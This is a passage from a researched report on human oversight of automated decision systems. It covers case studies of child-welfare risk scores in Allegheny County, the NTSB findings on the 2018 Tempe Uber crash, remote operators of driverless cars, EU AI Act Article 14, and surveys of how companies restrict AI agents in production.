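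The banks' definition of harm is also narrow. SR 26-2 defines model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences", and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that the guidelines they reviewed did not explicitly cover a firm's responsibilities to customers affected by a model. A creditworthy applicant rejected by a model may have some protection under other laws, such as fair-lending laws. But a validator who looks only at the bank's losses could miss the mistake, because the bank doesn't lose money to default on a loan it didn't make.

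## Child welfare and public agencies: overriding a risk score

A child welfare agency that misjudges a report may put a family through a needless investigation or leave a child in danger. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff use a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and they may overrule it. Researchers have interviewed these staff and analysed thousands of their past decisions, so the county offers a rare chance to compare what staff say with what they did.

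### What the call screener sees

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Teachers, relatives and others phone a hotline to report concerns. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report of child abuse, but staff decide whether to investigate reports of more general risk, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These make up about four in five reports, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). NCJA, a US criminal justice association, reports that Erin Dalton, the department's director, has defended the tool by arguing that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

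The tool draws on hundreds of items in government databases. An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center lists birth, public health insurance, mental health, jail and probation records among the tool's sources. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which combined two models. One predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if staff did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if staff did investigate. Each model scored every child in the report from 1 to 20, but staff saw only the highest of these scores. Scores of 15 and above appeared as high risk.

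Showing the highest score makes more children appear high risk. Each step on the scale corresponds to a twentieth of children, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), so about 30% of children would score 15 or more on a given model. If the scores were independent, a child with two scores would have a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) of appearing high risk, and a report on two siblings with two scores each would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). Scores within a family tend to be similar, which weakens the effect. Even so, 58% of the children in a corrected dataset analysed in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) fell into the high-risk band.

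The screener looks up the family's records, writes a report, recommends whether to investigate, and then runs the tool. A supervisor reads all this and decides. If the foster care score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory screen-in" label. The agency then investigates by default, and only a supervisor can override this, after recording the reasons. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors overrode the default for 21% of the children with this label.

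A second version replaced the first in late 2018. It predicts only foster care placement, no longer uses public assistance data, and takes some account of the type of allegation. Allegheny County DHS's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use and says it estimates the likelihood of "harm within two years". An earlier page, Allegheny County DHS (2019), says more precisely that the tool predicts foster care placement. Placement is an imperfect measure of harm because some harmed children stay at home and because the agency itself plays a part in removing children.

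### What workers know that the model does not

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews. The research team visited the hotline office twice in July 2021 to watch and interview nine screeners and four supervisors. Cheng and colleagues drew on the same visits, so the two papers' interviews are one body of evidence.

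The workers said they decided whether to overrule a score mainly by considering the details of the allegation and who made it. In one case, the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff overruled the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller was worried about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and staff decided to investigate.

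Repeated reports were a common reason for screeners to distrust the score. Earlier reports raise it, and separated parents sometimes report each other again and again during a custody dispute. The screeners had often spoken to the people involved and could judge whether the reports reflected danger or the dispute. They could misjudge this, since a parent in a custody dispute may be telling the truth. The interviews do not show how often the screeners were right.

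These overrides support the judgement assumption because the workers had information the model lacked, much of it from telephone calls. They did not need to be better than the model at finding patterns in county records. As Kawakami and colleagues point out, many laboratory experiments on AI-assisted decisions remove this advantage by giving the system all the information the person has and more.

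The workers knew much less about the tool itself. The county publishes its methods online, but it deliberately told staff little about how the model works because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work it out by betting informally on scores, or by running the tool with and without a family member and comparing the results. Their theories were often roughly right, but they wrongly believed that more people in a report always meant a higher score. In the model, having more children in a report slightly lowers the score. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 although the inputs appeared unchanged.

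The score was also meant to predict whether a child would be in foster care in two years, while most of the workers were trying to judge whether the child was safe now. Some thought that considering long-term risk was not part of their job. Others were willing to consider it but did not know how to weigh it against the immediate facts. All four supervisors and some of the screeners found the score useful when they were unsure. One screener thought it helped correct for personal bias, for example when judging whether a dirty house was dangerous or just offended the screener's own standards.

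### When managers count overrides

Analysts met monthly to discuss how often staff had overridden the mandatory label. Staff knew of no official limit on overrides, but some believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in certain months. One supervisor helped screeners think through high scores on low-risk allegations because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some workers said they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgement. The caseworkers who then had to investigate the family complained, and supervisors found it hard to explain their decisions because caseworkers did not see the score.

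The supervisors had less authority than the off-switch game assumes. They could overrule any score, but doing so took extra writing and might count against them. They also lacked what bank regulators call effective challenge, the standing to get a model changed. Workers could comment on scores through the override form, but several stopped because the replies explained why the score had been right.

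An override rate is also a poor measure of whether staff are using a tool properly. It counts a supervisor who overrules the score because the father is in jail the same way as one who overrules it without reading the file. To tell a correction from a mistake, managers have to read the reasons for the override and find out what happened to the child.

Most of the workers said the score played a minor part in their decisions. One screener said it had never changed their recommendation. But while the researchers were watching, the same screener saw a high score and switched from recommending no investigation to recommending one, saying, "I have to recommend it," even though the score was below the mandatory level. People may not be aware of how much a number influences them, which is a good reason to check what they say against records of their decisions.

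### The months when the scores were wrong

A fault in the tool made such a check possible. For more than a year after the launch, some database searches wrongly returned zero, so the tool calculated some scores from bad data. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score that staff saw with the score the model would have given with the right inputs. The two were usually close, but sometimes they differed enough to add or remove the mandatory label. The study covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the launch.

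The tool changed which reports staff investigated. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports that the correctly calculated model would have labelled mandatory.

Staff still used their own judgement when the displayed score was wrong. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The results suggest that they judged well, since the county opened a case for more than half of the under-scored families that staff investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Caseworkers are unlikely to have simply agreed with the score, because they did not see it, at least by the time of the 2021 interviews.

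Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, which shows only some ability to spot a wrong label. Some of the mislabeled families may have needed an investigation anyway, since a score just below 18 is also high. In the lower bands, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no such sign that staff had noticed an overestimate. Workers may fear missing a child in danger more than troubling a family unnecessarily, and the extra approval made it harder to reject the highest scores.

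The study counts a score as correct if it matches what the model would have produced with the right data, even though that output may be wrong about the child's safety. The study therefore shows that staff could partly make up for a data fault, but it cannot show that they caught errors the model makes when it is working as designed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did so well both because they could still open the original records, where the values were correct, and because they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. Newer staff may not do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another study of child abuse hotline screening, found that the decisions of less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had worked without the tool. By 2021, four of the nine Allegheny screeners in the interviews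 said they had never done the job without the tool.

Workers can correct individual cases without discovering the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, though this might also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

### Racial disparities with and without workers' discretion

Black children in the United States are more likely than white children to face a child welfare investigation. Cheng and colleagues compared what county staff did between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of letting the tool decide alone, in which the county would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more.

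Shortly before the paper appeared, the county told the team that it should have used a different dataset, partly because some identification numbers covered more than one child. Stapleton and colleagues repeated the analysis with the data the county recommended.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) | Gap in first analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
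| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| Tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20.0 |

The main result still held. The tool alone would have produced a gap between Black and white children's investigation rates more than twice as large as the workers did. Some of the difference arises because using the tool alone would have led to more investigations in both groups, but the relative gap was larger too. Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 16% under the workers.

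One screener guessed in an interview that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool. The corrected data imply that always following the first version, with a threshold of 15, would put about 27% more children under investigation.

The new data did not support an earlier finding that the tool alone was more accurate than the workers. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was the subject of another report within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the new data, the workers were slightly ahead, at 50.4% against 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. The measure also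 suits the tool better than the workers, who were not trying to predict either outcome.

There are other reasons for caution. The county has said it never lets the tool decide alone. The threshold of 15 gave one of the largest gaps of any that Cheng and colleagues tried, although the workers' gap was smaller at every threshold. A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because the children's needs may differ. The explanations for the smaller gap come from interviews held three years after the decisions. Most supervisors said they did not consider race. Five of the screeners said they considered bias in who gets reported, and several workers discounted scores that seemed to reflect a family's use of public services, a practice that would affect Black families more often.

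None of this shows that the workers would have done better without the tool. In the corrected data, the gap barely changed when the county introduced it. Other studies are more favourable. The county's summary of a Stanford evaluation it commissioned reports that the tool and related policy changes reduced the racial gap in investigations by 32%, although it does not mark that result as statistically significant. The summary also cites a study of the same county that found a significant reduction of 46%. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection that does not depend on comparing different years, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disproportion in investigations of low-risk children. A score can therefore be more racially unequal than workers' decisions and still help make those decisions more equal, provided workers remain free to disagree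 with it.

### Oversight in other public agencies

Allegheny County let outsiders watch its staff and published its tool's methods, which few agencies do. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 public-sector machine learning practitioners in five countries. They found a disconnect between the practitioners' constraints and the problems that researchers on fair and transparent machine learning were trying to solve. Among other needs, they identified help with tracking changes in data that an agency collects for other purposes. The Allegheny fault was a problem of this general kind, since it lay in the supply of data to the model.

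For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal). Well-established controls generally existed only where the law required them, as in data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility. Only one official knew of a body in their own organisation with formal authority over AI.

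The specialists who run those legally required controls can veto a project. But they usually act when something prompts them, such as a new project or a new type of data, and generally do not monitor a project after approving it. Several officials described the relationship between project teams and compliance staff as adversarial, and some teams reduced their plans before asking for approval. Project teams in Germany avoided compliance staff, while frontline workers in Allegheny feared that managers would object to their overrides.

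The interviews also cast doubt on the attention assumption. Officials said that staff outside the specialist digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw supervising an imperfect tool as one more burden. Yet Schmitz and colleagues argue that if agencies adopt AI agents, these operational staff will have to do much of the continuous oversight, because an agent acts too often for a separate unit to approve each step. Projects ran more smoothly where specialists from different departments worked together from the start.

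Six people cannot represent German government, and the first author recruited all of them through an AI course he coordinated. They probably know more about AI than most of their colleagues, which makes their reports of missing controls more worrying. But they were mainly describing how their agencies oversee digital projects now, so the conclusions about agents are partly predictions.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

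Many governments require a person to oversee any algorithm that affects important decisions. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar, reviewed 41 such policies and argued in 2022 that they can do more harm than good. He bases this on evidence that "people are unable to provide reliable oversight of algorithms", as quoted by Cheng and colleagues. If so, requiring oversight does not protect anyone from a bad tool, but it makes the tool look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when things go wrong. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

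Cheng and colleagues reply with their own results, in which discretion reduced a racial gap, and add De-Arteaga's finding that workers made up for wrong scores. These results show that oversight can work, but the workers had original records, information from callers and, in many cases, experience from before the tool. Oversight has worked less well in other settings. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in which judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. The evidence fits a narrower version of Green's claim, that a legal requirement for oversight is weak evidence that the oversight will work.

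Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, supports Green's worry about blame. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Laux says that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, and that this trust is misplaced if the human cannot oversee the system effectively. Laux also cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a frontline worker takes the blame for a failure of the technology. Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture, another guest, offers a more practical defence of oversight as one part of managing risk. Shah adds, in agreement with Green, that an organisation should not use a tool that is not ready for the job.

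### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

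In the text adopted in 2024, these duties apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as deciding who gets public benefits and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Laux attributes the delay to a lack of technical standards for carrying out the oversight. An agency should check whether the postponement is in force before it relies on the 2026 date.

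The EU AI Act does not apply in Pennsylvania, but the Allegheny tool shows how hard its wording would be to satisfy. Supervisors could disregard a score, as Article 14 requires, but an inspector who checked only for that ability would miss two problems. The county had withheld details of the tool, so supervisors could not easily understand its limits, and the monthly review of overrides discouraged some of them from using their authority.

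Laux makes a similar point about training. An organisation can hand an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and record that it has instructed them. Finding out whether the instructions work requires testing the overseer afterwards, which is slower and more expensive. The Allegheny fault suggests one such test. Showing staff false scores for families in current cases would be wrong, but an agency could give them old cases with some of the scores deliberately changed and count how many of the changes they catch.

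## Automated vehicles: taking control within seconds

A supervisor in Allegheny County could reread a family's file before overruling a risk score. Someone overseeing a car at 45 mph may have only a few seconds, and the car keeps moving while they decide, whereas the robot in the off-switch game waits. Vehicles are therefore a hard test of the authority assumption, including the idea that stopping is safe.

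People oversee automated vehicles in three main roles. A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test vehicle and takes over when the software goes wrong. The owner of a car with driver assistance does much the same job without pay or formal training. A remote worker helps a driverless car from an office, sometimes in another country.

| Role | What the person can see | What they can command | Time to act |
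|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The road, plus a screen in some test vehicles | Steering, brakes and accelerator | Seconds, often with no warning |
| Owner using driver assistance | The road and the car's display | Steering, brakes and accelerator | Seconds, often with no warning |
| Remote worker | Video and other data from the car | Mostly answers and suggested paths; at Tesla, also low-speed driving | Usually seconds, while the car drives itself or waits |

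### Safety drivers in China

For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues remotely interviewed 26 safety drivers in China between March and July 2022. They recruited through professional groups, social platforms and personal contacts, and sought out women and people from different companies. The 24 men and 2 women they interviewed came from eight companies, and most had driven for a living before. Training lasted from a few weeks to months, and one driver said that about half of their group had failed the exams.

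The drivers worked with two levels of automation. A Level 3 system prompts the driver to take over when it cannot handle a situation. A Level 4 system instead puts the car into a safe state, for example by pulling over. Neither could handle everything on public roads, so the drivers had to spot danger themselves and take over in time.

Employers disagreed about when drivers should take control. One company wanted drivers to hold back, because after an early takeover it couldn't see what the software would have done next. Another told them to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. Drivers said that in an emergency they ignored the guidelines and acted on instinct. Twenty-one of the 26 drivers preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be the right one.

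This is the opposite of automation bias, and Chu and colleagues contrast it with two earlier studies in which people under time pressure tended to accept the automated system's suggestion. But overruling the automation when it is working correctly can be as dangerous as accepting its mistakes. For 23 of the drivers, the automation also shut down as soon as they took control, so they had to handle the rest of the emergency alone.

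The interviews seem to support the attention assumption. Twenty-four drivers said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it, and few said that their attention faded. They usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, on unpredictable city streets, and a crash could have hurt them. But Chu and colleagues also suggest that the drivers may not have wanted to admit to lapses.

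Software updates made the drivers' job harder. Engineers gave only a rough description of each new version, so the drivers discovered its faults on the road. One driver nearly hit an obstacle while testing a car that an engineer had just described as fixed.

The drivers were also legally responsible for what the car did. Chinese traffic law at the time did not treat a self-driving car as a responsible party, so drivers lost licence points for violations the software had caused. Their companies could compensate them for fines but could not restore the points. Two thirds thought their company's way of assigning responsibility was unfair. One explained that a driver who takes over just before a crash may be blamed for helping to cause it, but has failed to do the job by not taking over.

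### Owners who supervise their own cars

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) reanalyses interviews with users of an early test version. The original researchers recruited 103 people through social media and interviewed them over Zoom, and 99 of the interviews were usable. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 users of the later, supervised version, 16 in the United States and one in Canada. The researchers chose Tesla partly because its active owner communities made drivers easier to recruit. Both groups are probably more enthusiastic and better informed than the average owner.

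The second team stopped at 17 interviews, partly because new ones were adding little and partly because it worried that software updates over several months would mean participants were describing different versions of the system. The assumption that the system stays the same can therefore fail for researchers as well as drivers. Researchers may learn little about how owners supervise the current version from accounts of the early one, which was widely seen as more error-prone.

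Owners also have less support than safety drivers. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) asked Tesla users where they had learned about the system, and the suggested answers included the company's website, the manual, online forums, YouTube and friends. Owners do not have to pass a company's takeover exam, and no manager limits their time at the wheel. As with AI scribes, when the system makes fewer mistakes, users get fewer reminders to keep checking. An American crash shows that even a trained, paid driver can stop watching.

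### Three seconds at 45 mph

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB used data from the vehicle and video from a camera facing the operator.

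About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. This is one response by one person, so it should not be treated as a typical takeover time. But it gives a sense of the distances involved. A car at 45 mph travels 66 feet per second, so in 3 seconds it covers

3 × 66 = 198 feet, or about 60 metres.

Tempe police found that the vehicle could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, or about 29.6 feet per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 45 mph (66 feet per second) takes 66² ÷ (2 × 29.6), or about 74 feet. Adding the 198 feet the car travels in the 3 seconds before braking gives a total of 272 feet. The car was about 350 feet from the pedestrian when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. An operator who noticed her then and took 3 seconds to brake could have stopped with almost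 80 feet to spare. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for 1 second | Still looking down |
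| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The software took so long because it kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements and so failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently. The company was relying on the operator during that second, but the car did not alert her until it was about 12 feet from the pedestrian.

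### What the camera recorded

The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and had received an award for her performance in late 2017. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake. But while the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. According to the content providers' records, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

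She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no such use. This discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about the Chinese drivers' accounts of their own attention, since interviewers usually have no video to check them against.

The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that can develop when a system usually works. Mitchell and colleagues argue, about AI more generally, that people who rarely need to intervene may also lose the skill to do it well. The Tempe crash is good evidence of lost attention but not of lost skill, since the operator had responded to an alert within 3 seconds on the same trip. One of the Chinese drivers thought they were still getting better at predicting the car's behaviour after about a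 year.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish's "moral crumple zone", which Laux applied to frontline workers in public agencies, is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over the system takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but it named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had made several of the relevant decisions months earlier:

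- In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more test vehicles.
- It switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph.
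- It had video of its operators but rarely checked it. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine.

Still, the operator had working brakes, a clear view and enough time, so she had considerable control. The Chinese drivers who lost licence points for the software's violations fit Elish's idea better. Uber, however, knew that some of its operators used their phones while driving, and it still relied on one person in each car to keep watching. Blaming only the operator would have left that arrangement in place. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

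### Remote workers who advise the car

Driverless services have nobody at the wheel to take over. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help the vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can offer information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Most of the others described similar limits.

In an example from Motional, a car that encounters unusual traffic controls at a pickup point stops and sends a proposed plan to a remote agent, who can see the surroundings through the car's outside cameras and sensors. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. The car carries out the manoeuvre only if its own software determines that it is safe. Tesla gives its staff more control. As a last resort, they can drive a stopped car directly, at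 up to 10 mph.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or one for about every 43 cars. This is possible because agents respond to requests instead of watching particular cars. When a car is uncertain, it sends a request, which the system assigns to an available agent. This avoids the long periods of passive watching that failed in Tempe, but it depends on the car detecting that it needs help, which may not happen if the car misreads a scene with high confidence.

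*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises Waymo for using remote agents in the Philippines, partly because of the delay in sending data. Waymo put the typical one-way delay at 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 within the United States. At 45 mph, a car travels about 16 feet in 250 milliseconds. But Waymo said that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", because the agent has to look at the scene and answer. A car could travel 200 feet in that time, so remote advice is of little use against an imminent collision wherever the agent sits. Waymo said that remote advice was not designed for this and that the car handles emergencies itself.

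Wrong advice is a more serious problem. The companies told the senator that their software would reject dangerous suggestions. But according to his office, an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. One incident cannot show how often this happens, and all seven companies refused to say how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot work out how much the cars depend on them. Markey's office is not neutral, since its press release announced that he would propose new rules for remote workers, but the companies could answer this criticism by publishing their intervention figures.

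There is little interview evidence from the remote workers themselves. The closest study, *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), tested the usability of an interface for giving commands to automated vehicles. Twelve of its 14 participants had extensive experience of operating ground vehicles remotely, and the other two had helped to develop such systems. It did not study robotaxi staff at work, so most details about their conditions come from employers. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Interviews could show whether staff feel rushed, and whether they think they can refuse to answer when the picture is unclear.

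### Stopping without a human

The companies deal with slow human reactions mainly by designing vehicles that can reach a safe state on their own. Engineers call this state a minimal risk condition. Aurora's truck is designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if remote staff do not respond. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an agent confirms it.

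This approach can work well without anyone ready to take over. Waymo reported that over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. That figure reflects the whole system, including ordinary driving, so it does not show how much automatic stopping contributed.

A stopped car can still be in danger or endanger others. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a car stranded in a lane of a high-speed road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla said it allows low-speed remote driving for a similar reason, because a car may have stopped somewhere unsafe and waiting for someone to collect it would take too long.

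Braking has its own risks. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while the software was driving, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB's count does not show how many of these rear-end crashes followed unnecessary braking, but the Chinese safety drivers described the same danger. Their cars drove so cautiously that they often slowed or stopped unexpectedly, and the drivers had to watch the traffic behind as well as the road ahead.

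Designers therefore have to decide where a car should stop and how hard it should brake, and make sure it detects danger early enough to do either. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep track of a person's earlier movements, allow for people crossing outside crosswalks and brake without the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time without the operator's help. Uber had by then also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which gives both the software and the operator more time to react.

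## AI agents in production: how companies limit and test them

Unlike a moving car, most AI agents that companies use can stop and wait while a person decides what to do. Engineers therefore decide in advance how much an agent may do before a person has to review its work. Setting such limits is a form of oversight that is less work for the overseer than constant watching.

The most detailed account of AI agents in production comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the engineers behind 20 agents and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. The main survey results cover only the 86 responses about agents that were in production or in a pilot with real users.

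### What the percentages are based on

Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varies a lot.

| Finding about deployed agents | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Run about ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| Run fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 survey responses |
| People check the output | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| Another language model scores the output | 52% | 31 survey responses |
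| Response times of minutes or longer are acceptable | 66% | 53 survey responses |
| Follow a workflow that engineers laid out beforehand | 80% | 20 interview cases |
| Have no benchmark set | 75% | 20 interview cases |

Only 31 of the 86 respondents answered the question about evaluation. Even in a random sample, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points for the 68% figure and 15 for the 74% figure. This sample was not random, because the team recruited through Berkeley events, an online course, social media and its own contacts. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Their abstract says that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, so 74% is the share who used human evaluation, not the share who relied on it most.

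The agents in all 20 interview cases had reached real users (14 were in full production and 6 in pilots), and there was no comparison group of agents that companies had abandoned. The interviews are therefore good evidence of why engineers chose tight limits, but they can't show that agents with looser limits would have failed.

### An insurance request, step by step

One of the 20 agents helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment, which American insurers often require before they pay. The agent always works through the same three stages. It looks up what the patient's insurance covers, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks. The agent works on its own within each stage, but it cannot add a stage, skip one or choose another goal.

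A second language model then gives each response a confidence score. Human experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the others. The agent assists nurses, who have the expertise to interpret its output.

If a coding agent makes a mistake, the program may fail to compile or fail a test, and the engineers find out quickly. The insurance agent has no such test, and its engineers say they learn of errors through real consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Suppose the agent starts leaving out evidence that one insurer wants. The insurer might take ten working days to refuse the first request. If the agent handles 200 requests a day, it will have processed 2,000 by then. The engineers may not be able to tell the cause from the refusal, since insurers also refuse requests that contain no mistakes. If the insurer approves a faulty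 request, the engineers may never hear about it.

They could catch more errors beforehand with a good set of test cases, but regulated fields have little public data. Pan and colleagues report that this team had to spend months collecting and labelling its own.

### Read-only access, sandboxes and approval points

Engineers limit the number of steps partly because mistakes accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It will complete 5 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, 10 steps 82% of the time and 50 steps only 36% of the time. A person who checks the work every ten steps can stop the agent from building forty more steps on a mistake, though checking does not make the agent more accurate.

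The interviewed teams also restricted what their agents could do.

| Control | How a team used it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | An agent diagnoses faults in online services and writes a bug report; engineers make any changes | Engineers act on a wrong diagnosis |
| Sandbox | An agent updates old code in a copy of the system; changes go live only after automated checks | The checks miss a fault |
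| Restricted tools | An agent reaches the live system only through functions that hide its details | The agent misuses a permitted function |
| User's permissions | An agent has the same access rights as the employee it is helping | The agent mishandles data the employee may see |
| Fixed workflow | The insurance agent follows its three stages | The agent makes a mistake within a stage |
| Approval point | An agent proposes an action and an expert approves it | The expert approves without reading closely |

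Six teams gave their agents read-only access and three used sandboxes. Only one of the 20 agents could explore freely, and it did so inside a sandbox.

An approval point is close to the off-switch game, where the robot announces an action and waits. The authority assumption is therefore more realistic for these agents than for cars or Duke's nurses. It holds because little happens during the wait. Fifteen of the 20 agents could work in the background, and some processed requests hourly or overnight. The other five had to respond in real time, including two voice agents, which cannot pause mid-conversation while somebody approves the next sentence.

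The controls differ in how much attention they need from people. An approval point gives no protection if the person approves requests without reading them, and the more often an agent stops to ask, the more likely people are to develop the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Read-only access and sandboxes work without anyone watching. They are safer for a company that doubts its staff will read every request carefully, but they also rule out some of the work an agent could do.

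### Agents in American healthcare

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) describe even tighter limits in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*. They interviewed 20 people involved in healthcare AI in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly all said that current systems need continuing human oversight, and one called them "0% autonomous". In one example, an assistant for programming brain-stimulation devices cut a clinician's work from fifteen minutes per patient to five, but the clinician still reviewed its settings before they took effect.

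The participants disagreed about what an agent is. Developers described agents in terms of planning, memory and tool use, while people closer to patient care often meant software that automates a workflow with definite steps. One participant would not call most current systems agents because they do only one task well. This disagreement matters for oversight because a hospital that buys an "agent" may get anything from a note-taking tool to a system that chains actions, and the two need different controls.

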